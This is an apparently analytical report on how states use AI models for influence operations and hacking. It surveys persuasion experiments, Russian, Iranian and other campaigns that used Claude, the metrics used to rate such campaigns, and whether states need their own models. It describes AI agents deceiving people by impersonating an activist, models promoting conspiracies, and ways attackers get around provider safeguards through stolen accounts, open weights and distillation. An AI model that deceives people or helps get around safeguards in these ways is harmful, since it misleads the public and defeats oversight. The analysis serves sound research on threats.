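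*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between receiving a message and accepting it. Suppose one state's radio station reaches a million people and another state's fake accounts reach 10,000, and each changes the minds of 1 percent. If AI triples that percentage for both, the first state goes from 10,000 changed minds to 30,000 and the second from 100 to 300. The gap between them also triples, and the second state can catch up only if AI helps it reach more people.

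### Producing content

At the height of its campaign around the 2016 US election, Russia's Internet Research Agency had 400 people producing almost 1,000 pieces of content a week, according to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*. A French advertising agency, LKM Company, recently used a single Claude account to run about 70 fake news sites. The agency published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, and Anthropic found that most of the articles it identified drew little visible engagement.

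*Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) is the best study of a real operation that switched to AI. It examines DC Weekly, a Russian influence operation's website that posed as an American news outlet. Until September 2023 its operators copied articles almost word for word from a few sources, mainly the right-wing site The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state broadcaster RT. Around 20 September they began rewriting articles with an OpenAI model. The researchers could date the switch because some articles still contained the model's notes about its instructions, such as a reminder to take a cynical tone about NATO.

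Wack and colleagues collected 22,889 articles from April to November 2023 and found that the site's daily output rose to 2.4 times its earlier level after it switched to AI. They used the site's busier months as the baseline, because output had dropped shortly before the switch and a comparison with that period would have exaggerated AI's effect. They could not rule out that the operators changed something else at the same time, such as hiring more people.

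The 2.4 figure is also hard to apply to other operations. Before using AI, DC Weekly copied and pasted its articles, which takes hardly any labour, so AI did not replace a large staff of writers. The increase may have come from choosing articles faster, since the operators also had the model score possible sources for importance. AI clearly added wording that a search engine could not trace to the original, and a slant to stories that had none. The site could now draw on Fox News and on Russian-language state media, which the model translated.

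Wack and colleagues also report that the average topic diversity of an article, measured by how evenly its text is spread over 28 topics, rose from 0.29 to 0.45. Because this measures the mix of topics within articles, it is only indirect evidence that the site as a whole covered more topics. The wider range of sources is better evidence of broader coverage.

The operators produced more articles after the switch. To test whether quality had fallen, the researchers showed 880 American adults articles about the war in Ukraine, drawn from ten published before the switch and ten published after. Both sets made readers more likely to agree with the articles' claims. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference could have been due to chance, and readers found the site equally credible with both sets.

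Those AI-generated articles mostly made DC Weekly look real. The site was probably useful to Russia because of over a dozen carefully invented stories, including one that Ukraine's President Zelensky had bought luxury yachts. The stories spread through the operation's contacts and some American politicians. Tens of thousands of people, including members of the US Congress, repeated the yacht story on social media, and the wider operation also placed stories with media in West Africa, Turkey, India and Egypt.

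Language staff have lost the most importance at this step. Three Iranian propaganda bodies used Claude to write in Farsi, Arabic, Urdu, Malay, Spanish and English, and planned to use 20 languages. In a Chinese operation to recruit informants among Uyghurs in Syria, an operator who knew no Arabic used Claude to write in the regional dialect and translate replies as they came in. The operator also had Claude check the messages in the role of an Arabic-speaking expert, a job that would once have needed a second linguist.

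Knowledge of the target country is harder to replace with AI. In the Central African Republic, a Russian operator gave Claude the topics and anti-French talking points. In Kenya, the person behind a batch of fake grassroots posts had chosen the core messages before using the model. A model can suggest grievances to exploit, but in Anthropic's cases people usually decided what to say and used AI to say it many times.

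### How much audience data is worth

An Istanbul company, BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, loaded census figures and millions of voter records into a platform for manipulating Malaysian elections. The company used Claude to plan messages on race, religion and royalty for all 222 parliamentary constituencies. If tailored messages work much better than general ones, a state that has bought or stolen such data has a real advantage, and its hackers add to its capacity for influence operations.

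Experiments suggest that personalising messages gives only a small advantage. Argyle and colleagues (2025) found that AI messages tailored to the reader were little more persuasive than a single generic message. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), which tested chatbots on British adults, also found a comparatively small effect from personalising arguments with data about the user. Data could still help an operation decide whom to contact, but these experiments tested only how tailoring affects people who are already reading the argument.

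Data about individuals is more useful when the aim is to deceive them. In an operation that Anthropic linked to the exiled Iranian opposition group MEK, an AI agent read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, copied his style and talked to his contacts, who apparently did not know they were talking to an AI. The operation also built profiles of people inside Iran by city, age, job and arrest history. For this kind of work, a state's surveillance records may be more useful than a national voter file.

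### Persuading people who are listening

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a person or an AI, and rated it again. A control group chatted about something non-political. The human persuaders competed for cash prizes, and the debaters among them chose the issues and had weeks to prepare.

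| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion compared with control, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching against the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The lead disappeared when the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as the debaters. Those limits cut the number of checkable claims it made per conversation from about 37 to about 12. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones did. So AI seems to win by supplying more arguments than a person can type, and a state with many skilled persuaders has little advantage over one that rents a model, at least in text.

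In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the control group, AI raised donations by 21.3 pence and professional fundraisers raised them by 6.6 pence. Participants were giving up their own money, which makes it harder to dismiss the other results as people telling researchers what the researchers wanted to hear.

When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* found that 36 to 42 percent of the persuasive effect remained after a month. A state that wants a lasting change therefore has to keep reaching the same people, which is easier with a radio station than with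 a chatbot they talked to once.

AI can also persuade people of false claims. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans talk with an AI about a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The AI could substantially raise belief in the theory as well as lower it. Arguing against the theory had a large effect on the mock social media posts that participants then wrote, but arguing for it had little effect. If that holds outside the experiment, AI can convince people of a falsehood without getting them to spread it. One of the models, GPT-5.2, almost entirely refused to promote conspiracies, so the choice of model also matters.

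Researchers disagree about how much more persuasive AI is than ordinary political messages. In two experiments with 19,145 people, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, found that models from four American companies were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Argyle and colleagues found that talking with an AI persuaded people little more than one generic message did. Newer models may explain the difference. Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) covers studies during recent American, Canadian and Polish elections, in which chatbots shifted some voters by up to 10 points on a 100-point scale. Participants in all of these studies had agreed to take part.

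Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something closer to a covert operation. For eight weeks, 3,160 people used a chatbot. For one group it quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. A second group had an ordinary chatbot, and a third had the ordinary chatbot followed by one openly persuasive conversation. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 1 percentage point and the single open conversation by 21. (Measured in standard deviations, the usual scale for comparing such effects, the figures are 0.034 and 0.36, so the open conversation was about ten times as strong on that scale.)

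Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger, because a chatbot can't force anyone into a political argument. That fits the view that attention is scarce. But a tiny effect can matter if it reaches enough people. If a state secretly controlled a chatbot with 10 million foreign users, and an effect of one percentage point held for all of them, it could change about 100,000 answers. It would need about 476,000 people to complete an open conversation to achieve the same result. Very few states could get that many foreigners to use a chatbot they secretly controlled.

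Getting people to sit through a conversation is hard. Tadepalli reports that in one campaign during the 2026 US midterm elections, only 1.7 percent of the voters whom chatbots texted replied. At that rate, texting a million people would bring 17,000 replies. Even if everyone who replied shifted as much as the participants in the open conversation did, about 3,600 would change their answer, and most of them would probably change back within a year. A foreign government that has to hide its identity is unlikely to get a better response.

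Tadepalli also points out that Republicans paid for about 90 percent of AI-generated advertising in those elections, yet polls underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races. This is weak evidence, because many things affect an election and the Republicans might have done worse without the advertisements.

### How the Breakout Scale measures spread

Outsiders can rarely tell whether an operation changed anyone's mind. In *The Breakout Scale* (2020), Ben Nimmo, an investigator of influence operations, describes two opposing rallies that Russia's Internet Research Agency (IRA) secretly organised in Houston in May 2016. Fewer than a dozen people came to one and about 60 to the other, and nobody was hurt. An analyst can't say whether the operation succeeded without knowing what the IRA wanted.

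Nimmo therefore measures how far a message travels from the group where the operators first planted it. He reasons that an operation has to reach a community before it can influence its members, and that analysts can observe this spread while the operation is still running.

| Category | How far the message has spread |
|---|---|
| 1 | One platform, within the first community |
| 2 | Several communities on one platform, or several platforms without leaving the first community |
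| 3 | Several communities on several platforms |
| 4 | Mainstream media repeat it |
| 5 | Celebrities, politicians or other prominent people repeat it |
| 6 | It leads to a policy response or other concrete action, or carries a call for violence |

By these definitions, the yacht story reached at least Category 5. The categories only rank operations, so averaging a country's ratings would make little sense. A rating also describes an operation at one moment. The IRA's content spread little in 2014, reached the top of the scale in late 2016 and was back on a single platform with limited spread by October 2019. Scoring Russia by the IRA alone would therefore have given very different results depending on the year.

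The scale works badly for operations that don't try to go viral, as *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues. An operation that Anthropic attributes to United Arab Emirates officials produced testimony for two people to deliver at the UN Human Rights Council as if they were independent witnesses. It also compiled files on 18 members of the European Parliament. If such work changes a few votes, it may matter more than a message a million people scroll past, but a scale of public spread would barely register its success.

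### Nine operations, and the one with a radio station

Anthropic's September 2026 report describes nine influence operations that used Claude. It ties four of them to states and gives eight a Breakout rating.

| Who was behind it, according to Anthropic | Main channels | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Russia, in the Central African Republic | Radio station, Telegram, local news outlets | 4 |
| Staff and contractors of Russian state media | RT, Sputnik, RIA Novosti | None given |
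| Three Iranian propaganda bodies | Iranian messaging platforms, foreign social media | 3 |
| Officials of the United Arab Emirates | About 300 fake influencer accounts, a front charity | 3 |
| A supporter of Bangladesh's Awami League | Videos on three platforms | 3 |
| The Iranian opposition group MEK | Its own television, radio and social media | 2 |
| French advertising agency, clients unknown | About 70 fake news sites | 2 |
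| Turkish company, targeting Malaysia | About 1,000 fake accounts, a fake news site | 2 |
| Unknown operator in Kenya | Fake accounts on one platform | 1 |

The operation that spread furthest used Radio Lengo Songo, a station in the Central African Republic that Russia's Wagner Group founded in 2017. The operator also got material onto the national broadcaster in exchange for places on a Russian training programme for journalists. Claude turned talking points into scripts and wrote staff contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to Russia. It also scored employees' articles and recommended whom to dismiss. AI did much of the office work, but Russia already had the station and the connections.

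Staff and contractors of Russian state media similarly used Claude as an extra editor on an existing news desk. It let one person produce far more than before, for outlets that already had audiences. The known results range from a Telegram post with about 2,000 views to text that RT broadcast. Anthropic couldn't tell how much of the outlets' total output involved Claude, and nobody has measured how the Claude-assisted material affected audiences' opinions.

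The ratings support the case for distribution less firmly than they first appear to. Nimmo's Category 3 requires a message to reach new communities on several platforms. Anthropic gave the Bangladeshi operation a 3 but found no evidence that its videos reached anyone beyond the accounts that posted them, so it is a 2 by Nimmo's definition. The MEK operation had satellite television and shortwave radio but got a 2, while the Russian operation got a 4 partly for broadcasting on a station that Russia's own side had set up. Analysts who want to use these numbers should rate the cases again from the descriptions.

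Anthropic also stopped some operations early. It closed the French agency's account before the sites had built an audience, which partly explains that operation's low rating. And it chose the nine cases because they were notable. Still, OpenAI's first report on such operations, in 2024, found the same lack of spread. None of the five it described rated above 2, according to Tadepalli, and some used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts.

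States without a broadcaster can reach people through someone else's audience. Russian military intelligence did this in 2016 after hacking the Democratic National Committee, when WikiLeaks offered to publish the stolen emails because it would have more impact. The leak led the committee's chair to resign. More recently, Reader Supported News' *A Pro-Russia Disinformation Campaign Is Using Free AI Tools* reports that a campaign called Operation Overload emailed examples of its AI-made fakes to hundreds of media and fact-checking organisations and asked them to investigate. Even a debunking spreads the content. Distribution is therefore less of a bottleneck for influence operations than fissile material is for nuclear weapons.

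### Avoiding removal

Social media companies remove fake accounts in large numbers. Between January 2019 and November 2020, Facebook and Twitter said they had removed more than 317,000 accounts and pages linked to governments and political parties. AI makes lost accounts and sites easier to replace. The Malaysian platform automatically gave its fake accounts a period of ordinary-looking activity before using them. After the BBC exposed DC Weekly in December 2023, its operators quickly put up several very similar sites.

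Producing everything from one place is cheap, but it also leaves a pattern that makes an operation easier to find, much as public attack frameworks do in hacking. In September 2025, the French agency's sites published nearly identical articles about the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo within three minutes of each other. The sites also shared hosting, which let investigators tie all 70 to one operator.

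How long a fake account lasts also depends on decisions outside the attacking state's control. Bluesky suspended 65 percent of Operation Overload's fake accounts, while researchers complained that X had done very little. Axios reports that by August 2025 the FBI, the State Department and the US cybersecurity agency CISA had each cut the offices that shared information with companies about foreign operations. These cuts raise every attacker's chances without adding to any attacking state's capacity, so they belong in an estimate of the target's vulnerability.

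Platforms cannot remove what a state broadcaster sends from its own transmitter, but governments can still ban the broadcaster, as the European Union did with RT and Sputnik in 2022. A banned channel takes longer to replace than fake accounts because its audience has to find it again.

### Oxford's tiers of "cyber troops"

Researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute graded countries' capacity for online influence operations before modern chatbots existed. *Industrialized Disinformation* (Bradshaw, Bailey and Howard, 2021) defines cyber troops as government or party actors who manipulate public opinion online, and reports them in 81 countries in 2020. The researchers searched news reports, wrote a case study of each country and had experts check it.

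They then sorted countries into three tiers of capacity. Low-capacity teams are small, use few techniques and mostly operate domestically around elections. Medium-capacity teams have full-time staff all year and more varied methods, and some work abroad. High-capacity teams have large staffs and budgets, fund research, and operate both domestically and abroad. The tiers don't come from a formula with published weights, so readers can't tell how much staff size counts relative to budget.

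The inventory's evidence is uneven. The researchers relied on English-language reporting for China, North Korea and Syria, among others, and acknowledge that some activity never becomes public, so a country with investigative journalists may look more active than one without them. The inventory also covers domestic manipulation, including by political parties, which the researchers found in 61 countries. A ruling party that floods its own country's social media before an election may be unable to influence people abroad.

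AI undermines the tiers' emphasis on staff more than their other criteria. In Anthropic's Bangladeshi case, one person with 29 Claude accounts produced at least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories. That operation would rank at the bottom by staff but much higher by output. Permanence is also a weaker sign of capacity than it was, because a team can store its instructions and approved sources in files that an AI agent can reuse after months of inactivity.

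Other parts of the Oxford approach remain more relevant. It counted state-funded media among government actors and recorded when governments worked with influencers (51 countries) or private firms (48 countries, up from 9 in 2017). These are ways to reach an audience or to hire someone who can. Documented contracts with private firms since 2009 total almost $60 million, which the researchers consider well below the true figure. Even if the true total were several times higher, it would be spread over more than a decade and dozens of countries, so a small government could afford that level of spending.

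Contractors complicate any national score. The French agency published 318 articles about the Democratic Republic of Congo, most of which supported the Congolese government's position. Anthropic suspects that a customer with a stake in the conflict commissioned them, but found no sign that any government directed the work. It would be a mistake to credit that capacity to France just because the agency is based there. A score should count a state's money and willingness to hire such firms, wherever the firms are.

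### Which capacities deserve the weight

Analysts should give the most weight to a state's real audience abroad, measured in the country under attack. Russia has a friendly station and useful contacts in the Central African Republic, but these don't help it influence people in Japan. A single score for each state can't show this difference, so a table scoring each attacker against each target would be more useful than a ranking. The number of channels or followers is a poor measure of audience, since the French agency had 70 news sites and hardly any readers.

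The next most important capacities are people who know the target country and relationships with its editors, politicians and influencers. A state needs few such people, because AI can turn one person's judgement about a local quarrel into thousands of posts. The relationships often come from intelligence services and embassies, and AI can't take them over.

Writers, translators and fake accounts should count for little. Audience data should count for somewhat more if the state targets individuals. The new methods require a capable model, but access to one is too common to distinguish states much. The National Cyber Power Index scores states on information control, but its measure combines capability with intent.

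The states that gain most from AI are probably those that already reach foreign audiences but lacked the staff to use that reach fully, such as a government with a satellite channel that could only afford to make programmes in two languages. A small state with no foreign audience can use AI to produce many articles, but it gains very little influence unless a politician or newspaper picks one up. That can happen as easily for a small state as for a large one, so analysts should give small states wider error margins instead of scoring them at zero.

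This weighting would have to change if a state could hold long conversations with large numbers of foreigners who wanted to talk. AI companions and popular chatbots already hold such conversations, so their owners could reach foreigners without a radio station. The covert experiment suggests that the effect on each user would be small, but it tested only one policy for eight weeks, and a government could continue for years.

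## Does a state need its own advanced AI, or is access to a model enough?

A government can rent a model from a company, run a downloaded copy on its own computers, or use one built by a domestic laboratory. Analysts give a country's chips, AI researchers and laboratories a lot of weight for all three threats if they think a state needs its own AI, and little if they think renting is enough. The disagreement is smaller than it looks because a downloaded copy gives a state most of the privacy of ownership without the expense of building a model.

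### The case for access

Hacquebord's view that access is what matters comes from observing state-backed hackers. They benefit from public AI tools even when their own countries lack the resources to develop them, according to LBC. In one case, a hacker was using an American service to work through a network and switched to a Chinese one when the American service became unreliable. TrendAI could not confidently identify the hacker. But if a hacker can switch services during a break-in, a ban by one company won't stop a government for long.

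Anthropic bases its stronger claim, that AI has closed the gap in labour and tools between states and individuals, on cases it published in September 2026. A state spy, various criminals and a lone hacktivist each kept up attacks on many victims. Anthropic says these attacks would have taken many skilled operators a year earlier. The hacktivist, a French speaker, used stolen access to AI models to target European political parties, media and think tanks. The attacker broke into at least four websites through a previously undocumented flaw and took about 140,000 records from a platform for managing political campaigns.

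The hacktivist did a lot for one person, but a party's website is usually an easier target than the ministries and drone makers that GTG-20006 attacked, and the hacktivist had nothing comparable to that group's access to hotel networks. Individuals can now run campaigns in much the same way as states, but these cases don't show that they can reach the same targets. Google Threat Intelligence Group was also more cautious in its assessment of late 2025, when its analysts had not seen state hackers or influence operators achieve "breakthrough capabilities" with AI. Much stronger models came out in 2026, so that assessment is weak evidence against a claim made in September.

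Another of Anthropic's findings is better evidence that access is enough. The attackers used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The company found no misuse of its strongest models, Fable and Mythos, except in one case where someone was copying a model's abilities. The campaigns it describes therefore didn't need the best AI available, though safeguards on the strongest models may also have kept attackers away.

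### The case for ownership

An intelligence service with a secret collection of exploits, or a weapons institute with decades of test records, can hardly send them to a foreign company. To train a model on such data, it needs the model on its own computers. The NCSC expected this kind of training to set highly capable states apart in cyberattacks. No public case shows a state doing it, though a state would keep it secret. But a state can also train a downloaded model on its secret data, so this is a much stronger reason to give weight to a team of AI specialists and a moderate supply of chips than to a national laboratory that builds models from scratch.

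Privacy is a reason to avoid domestic AI services as well as foreign ones. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* describes how the Chinese companies Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded customers' requests to Claude and presented its answers as their own. One customer was probably affiliated with the Chinese military, and the exposed material included surveillance footage of a person being tracked. The customer presumably thought the footage would stay in China. Running a model on its own computers would have protected the customer better than buying from a Chinese company.

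An AI company can also refuse to help. When hackers attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, it sought help from leading closed models, but their safeguards blocked its requests, so it defended itself with GLM, an open-weight Chinese model, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*. A hostile government can expect even less help from closed models.

Developers now withhold some models from most customers. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because of the model's hacking ability, according to the research group Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). In June, the Trump administration was still debating how best to release the later Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026).

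*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), gives an idea of what a state loses when a developer withholds a model. One test measures how far a model gets in turning a known browser flaw into a working attack, and another uses difficult puzzles from a hacking training site.

| Model | Who could get it | Browser attacks, score | Hacking puzzles solved |
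|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Selected organisations | 57.2% | 65.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | Paying customers | 40.7% | 70.5% |
| Opus 4.8 | Paying customers | 38.1% | 48.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | Anyone with enough chips | 21.4% | 39.3% |

On browser attacks, GPT-5.5 reached about 71 percent of the score of the restricted model, Mythos Preview, and GLM-5.2 reached about 37 percent. On the puzzles, GPT-5.5 did better than Mythos Preview. So how much a state loses by not having the restricted model depends a great deal on the task.

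The table probably also overstates what hostile states can get from commercial models. CAISI ran these tests on the American models without the outer layer of safeguards that ordinary customers face. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2's safeguards, the model did not refuse any of ten browser tasks. An attacker might therefore get more from a weaker model if the stronger one refuses to help.

A domestic laboratory can give its government access to unpublished versions of its models. In October 2026, Moonshot removed hacking data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro before releasing its weights. The published model scored 81.0 percent on the company's hacking test, while a similar version trained without this filtering scored 90.5 percent, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. Russia or Iran can download the published model, while a Chinese agency could also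 ask Moonshot for the stronger version. There is no evidence that any agency has done so.

In *AI Sovereignty*, Clancy and Naugle (2026) defend ownership by comparing AI to air power. A country that buys foreign aircraft always relies on a foreign supplier, and one that uses someone else's airfield can lose access to it. The comparison fits a rented model well but a downloaded one less well, because a downloaded model needs no spare parts and keeps working if its developer objects, although it becomes outdated as an aircraft does.

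Clancy and Naugle's proposed measure of AI sovereignty divides the computing power a country controls by all the computing power it uses. A country that uses 100 units and controls 40 of them scores 0.4. A country with a single unit of its own and no foreign supply scores a perfect 1, though it can do far less. Because the ratio measures independence rather than strength, they measure national power separately. An analyst who used only the ratio would rank isolated countries too high.

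### How far behind are downloadable models?

If open-weight models were as good as the best closed ones, it would hardly matter whether a state had its own. Several groups have measured the gap by finding how old a closed model is when an open one matches it. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, does this for hacking. Mozilla did it for the length of task a model can complete, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) compares general test scores.

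| Source | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, models from January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, models from mid-2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of task | 4.4 months |
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | General test scores | 93 days |

Raschka's figure is for Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model. Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind, so a state that could not use Chinese models would face a gap almost twice as long.

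Measuring the gap between open and closed models in months can understate the difference in ability. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched closed models from February on AISI's shorter hacking tasks. But in April, AISI saw some of the largest jumps it has recorded, with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and it warns that its estimate doesn't predict whether open models will repeat them. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled.

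Kimi K3, released in July, shows that a model's general score is a poor guide to how useful it is for a particular kind of misuse. Mint's *America's AI labs are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals* calls it only slightly less capable than the latest American models, but *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) places it "significantly below" them at hacking. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) gives its overall score as 32.2 percent, against an average of 76.2 percent for the top American models.

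The short gaps also apply only to those who can run the largest open models. Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla lists 64 or more AI chips for serving it. On the general index Mozilla used, the best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top, and the best that fits on one chip scored 23 points below. At an assumed $40,000 per chip, 64 chips would cost about $2.6 million. Most hacktivists could not afford that, but a government could if someone were willing to sell it the chips.

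### Comparing the sources of access

| Source | Cost to a state | Quality | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial account | Low, paid by use | Best models on sale, with safeguards | The provider can see requests and ban the account |
| Stolen account | Very low | The same, or worse if a middleman cheats | The provider can see requests but may blame the account's owner |
| Open-weight model | Chips, electricity and a few specialists | Months behind | No provider is watching |
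| Distilled model | A laboratory and a very large number of queries | Uneven | The copied model's developer may notice the copying but can't see later use |
| Domestic frontier model | Highest | Can include unpublished versions | No foreign provider is watching |

Price should matter little to a government choosing between these models. Each attempt at one of AISI's simulated network attacks cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with the weaker DeepSeek V4-Pro. A thousand attempts with Opus would cost $85,000, less than 1 percent of the $10 million that RAND allows for a standard operation by a leading state institution. Google's finding that cost is a barrier probably applies more to small groups, or to states that want to run very many agents.

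Attackers can use AI models through stolen access, but they can usually steal access only to models that a developer already sells. Criminals linked to the ShinyHunters group used one victim's access to AI for about three weeks. Another criminal group attacked roughly 30 AI companies in about four days and tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, all of which failed. A first-rate intelligence service might do better, so this failure isn't strong evidence that unreleased models are safe from states. Buyers of stolen access also risk fraud. One group sold cheap "Claude" access that secretly used a different model, and it stole its customers' passwords.

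Distillation means training a new model on the answers of a stronger one. The technique is common, and Google sells tools for it, but leading developers forbid customers to copy their models this way. In September 2026, three US agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of doing so on an industrial scale since 2024. They said the companies had extracted billions of tokens, the units of text that models process, probably with the Chinese government's awareness, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). Government awareness wouldn't show that the companies were acting under state direction. Whether the state can use the models they built matters more for measuring national capacity.

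The agencies also called distillation a critical part of China's AI industrial policy, according to CyberScoop. CrowdStrike co-founder Dmitri Alperovitch made the weaker claim in Just Security that it is part of the reason for China's rapid progress. If distillation explains most of that progress, China's AI laboratories deserve less weight, because American companies could reduce the laboratories' output by blocking distillation. The laboratories deserve nearly full weight if it explains only part of the progress.

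Copying a model on this scale is hard to hide. Anthropic measured nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts, or about 850 per account, in a campaign by operators affiliated with Alibaba. Google can respond to such campaigns in real time to make the copy worse. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has argued that the abilities of distilled models may not last as detection improves, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). A finished copy keeps its abilities, so his argument applies mainly to the next copy, which would have to be made from a newer model.

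Distillation may also copy some abilities better than others. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests this as an explanation for K3's weakness at hacking. That would make sense if the copied models refuse to help with attacks, because the copy would have few examples to learn from. If so, a distilled model could nearly match the original on general tests and still be a poor substitute for it in the kinds of misuse that concern analysts.

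Building a model is the most expensive option, though perhaps less expensive than governments assume. Z.ai had only $105 million of revenue in 2025, and by June 2026 it had built what was probably the best open-weight model in the world. It also had money from investors and, if the accusations are right, some training material from American competitors. A medium-sized state trying to do the same would have trouble finding researchers and chips.

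### What chip controls can take away

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs American export controls, requires licences for advanced chips meant for companies headquartered in China, even when the chips go to another country, as it restated in May guidance (BIS, 2026). Chinese laboratories could still rent time on chips others owned. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 now requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

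Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses such access entirely, unnamed sources told The Business Times. A rule aimed at China could therefore also affect hackers in other countries, such as Russia or Iran, who rely on Chinese open-weight models. If a model is three months behind the frontier when it comes out, it will be nine months behind by the time its successor arrives six months later, or fifteen months behind if the successor takes a year. Releases by other laboratories would keep the real gap shorter.

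Chip controls limit the building of new models much more than the use of existing ones. A state that can get a few dozen chips can keep running any model it has already downloaded. The controls have also had mixed results in limiting the building of new models. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) points out that Chinese companies trained strong models on chips that complied with US rules. The policy also changes often. In December 2025, the United States allowed some Chinese customers to buy previously withheld advanced Nvidia chips.

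Gupta and Reddie argue that computing power is a poor measure of danger, because small systems built for one task can be effective weapons. Ukraine's armed forces, for example, use models about a thousand times smaller than the smallest language models, and run them on modest hardware. The argument applies well to biological design tools, which are also specialised, but less well to hacking, where the large general models in CAISI's tests differ greatly in ability. Analysts should therefore give a country's total computing power modest weight and ask what the country needs it for.

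### Why organisations may matter more than either

A third group of scholars thinks this debate overemphasises the technology. In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), political scientist Michael Horowitz argues that the spread of a military innovation depends on its cost and how much an organisation must change to use it. Aircraft carriers require a lot of money and organisational change, so few navies have mastered them. Suicide bombing is cheap, but some long-established armed groups, such as the Provisional IRA, did not adopt it, which Horowitz attributes to their settled ways of operating.

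AI models are cheap to rent, so Horowitz's theory suggests that the main barrier to using them is organisational. An agency has to let software do work that its officers are used to doing, and change its rules on who approves what. In a 2018 article on AI and the balance of power, he added that AI developed by companies will probably spread faster than AI that only armed forces develop. Leading states would then lose their advantage sooner in general-purpose AI than in secret systems built for one purpose.

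How often an agency uses a model can matter more than how capable the model is. Suppose one agency's model improves an operation by 30 percent, but its officers use it in a fifth of their operations. Another agency's weaker model improves an operation by 20 percent, and its officers use it in four fifths. Averaged over all operations, the first agency gains 6 percent and the second 16 percent.

Jeffrey Ding, also a political scientist, makes a related argument about whole economies in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He thinks countries gain more from spreading general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computers, through many industries than from inventing them first. In the decades before the First World War, Germany led in chemistry, but the United States spread new machinery more widely because it had a broader base of mechanical engineers. He also argues that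 observers overrate China's power when they look at its inventions and neglect its weaker record of spreading them.

Ding's theory applies poorly to small secret programmes. It explains economic growth over decades, but a hacking unit of 100 people can adopt a model without waiting for the rest of the country. The theory applies better to misuse that depends on general industry, such as making chemical or nuclear weapons, and it helps explain where an agency's recruits come from.

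Recent cases provide some evidence for the organisational view. TrendAI considers China's AI industry stronger than Russia's, yet GTG-20006 ran one of the most automated operations on record. Business adoption is a weaker parallel. Mozilla found that 73 percent of large enterprises had adopted closed models and 57 percent open ones, even though the difference in quality was small. Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle* explains that an organisation running its own model must handle infrastructure, security and updates itself. An intelligence service has much stronger reasons than a business to do this work, but it still needs people who can do it.

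Neither Horowitz nor Ding shows that access is unimportant, and good organisation can't make up for having no capable model. But most governments can now get one, so organisation probably explains more of the difference between them. Analysts can look for signs of good organisation, such as automated workflows that reappear across several campaigns, though these become visible only when investigators catch someone.

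### Cyberattacks: access is enough for most, but a lead is valuable

Access to a commercial or open-weight model is enough for most espionage and theft, as GTG-1002 and GTG-20006 showed. A state that has lost its commercial accounts can use downloaded models instead, with some loss of quality. A score for cyberattacks should therefore give little weight to where the model comes from.

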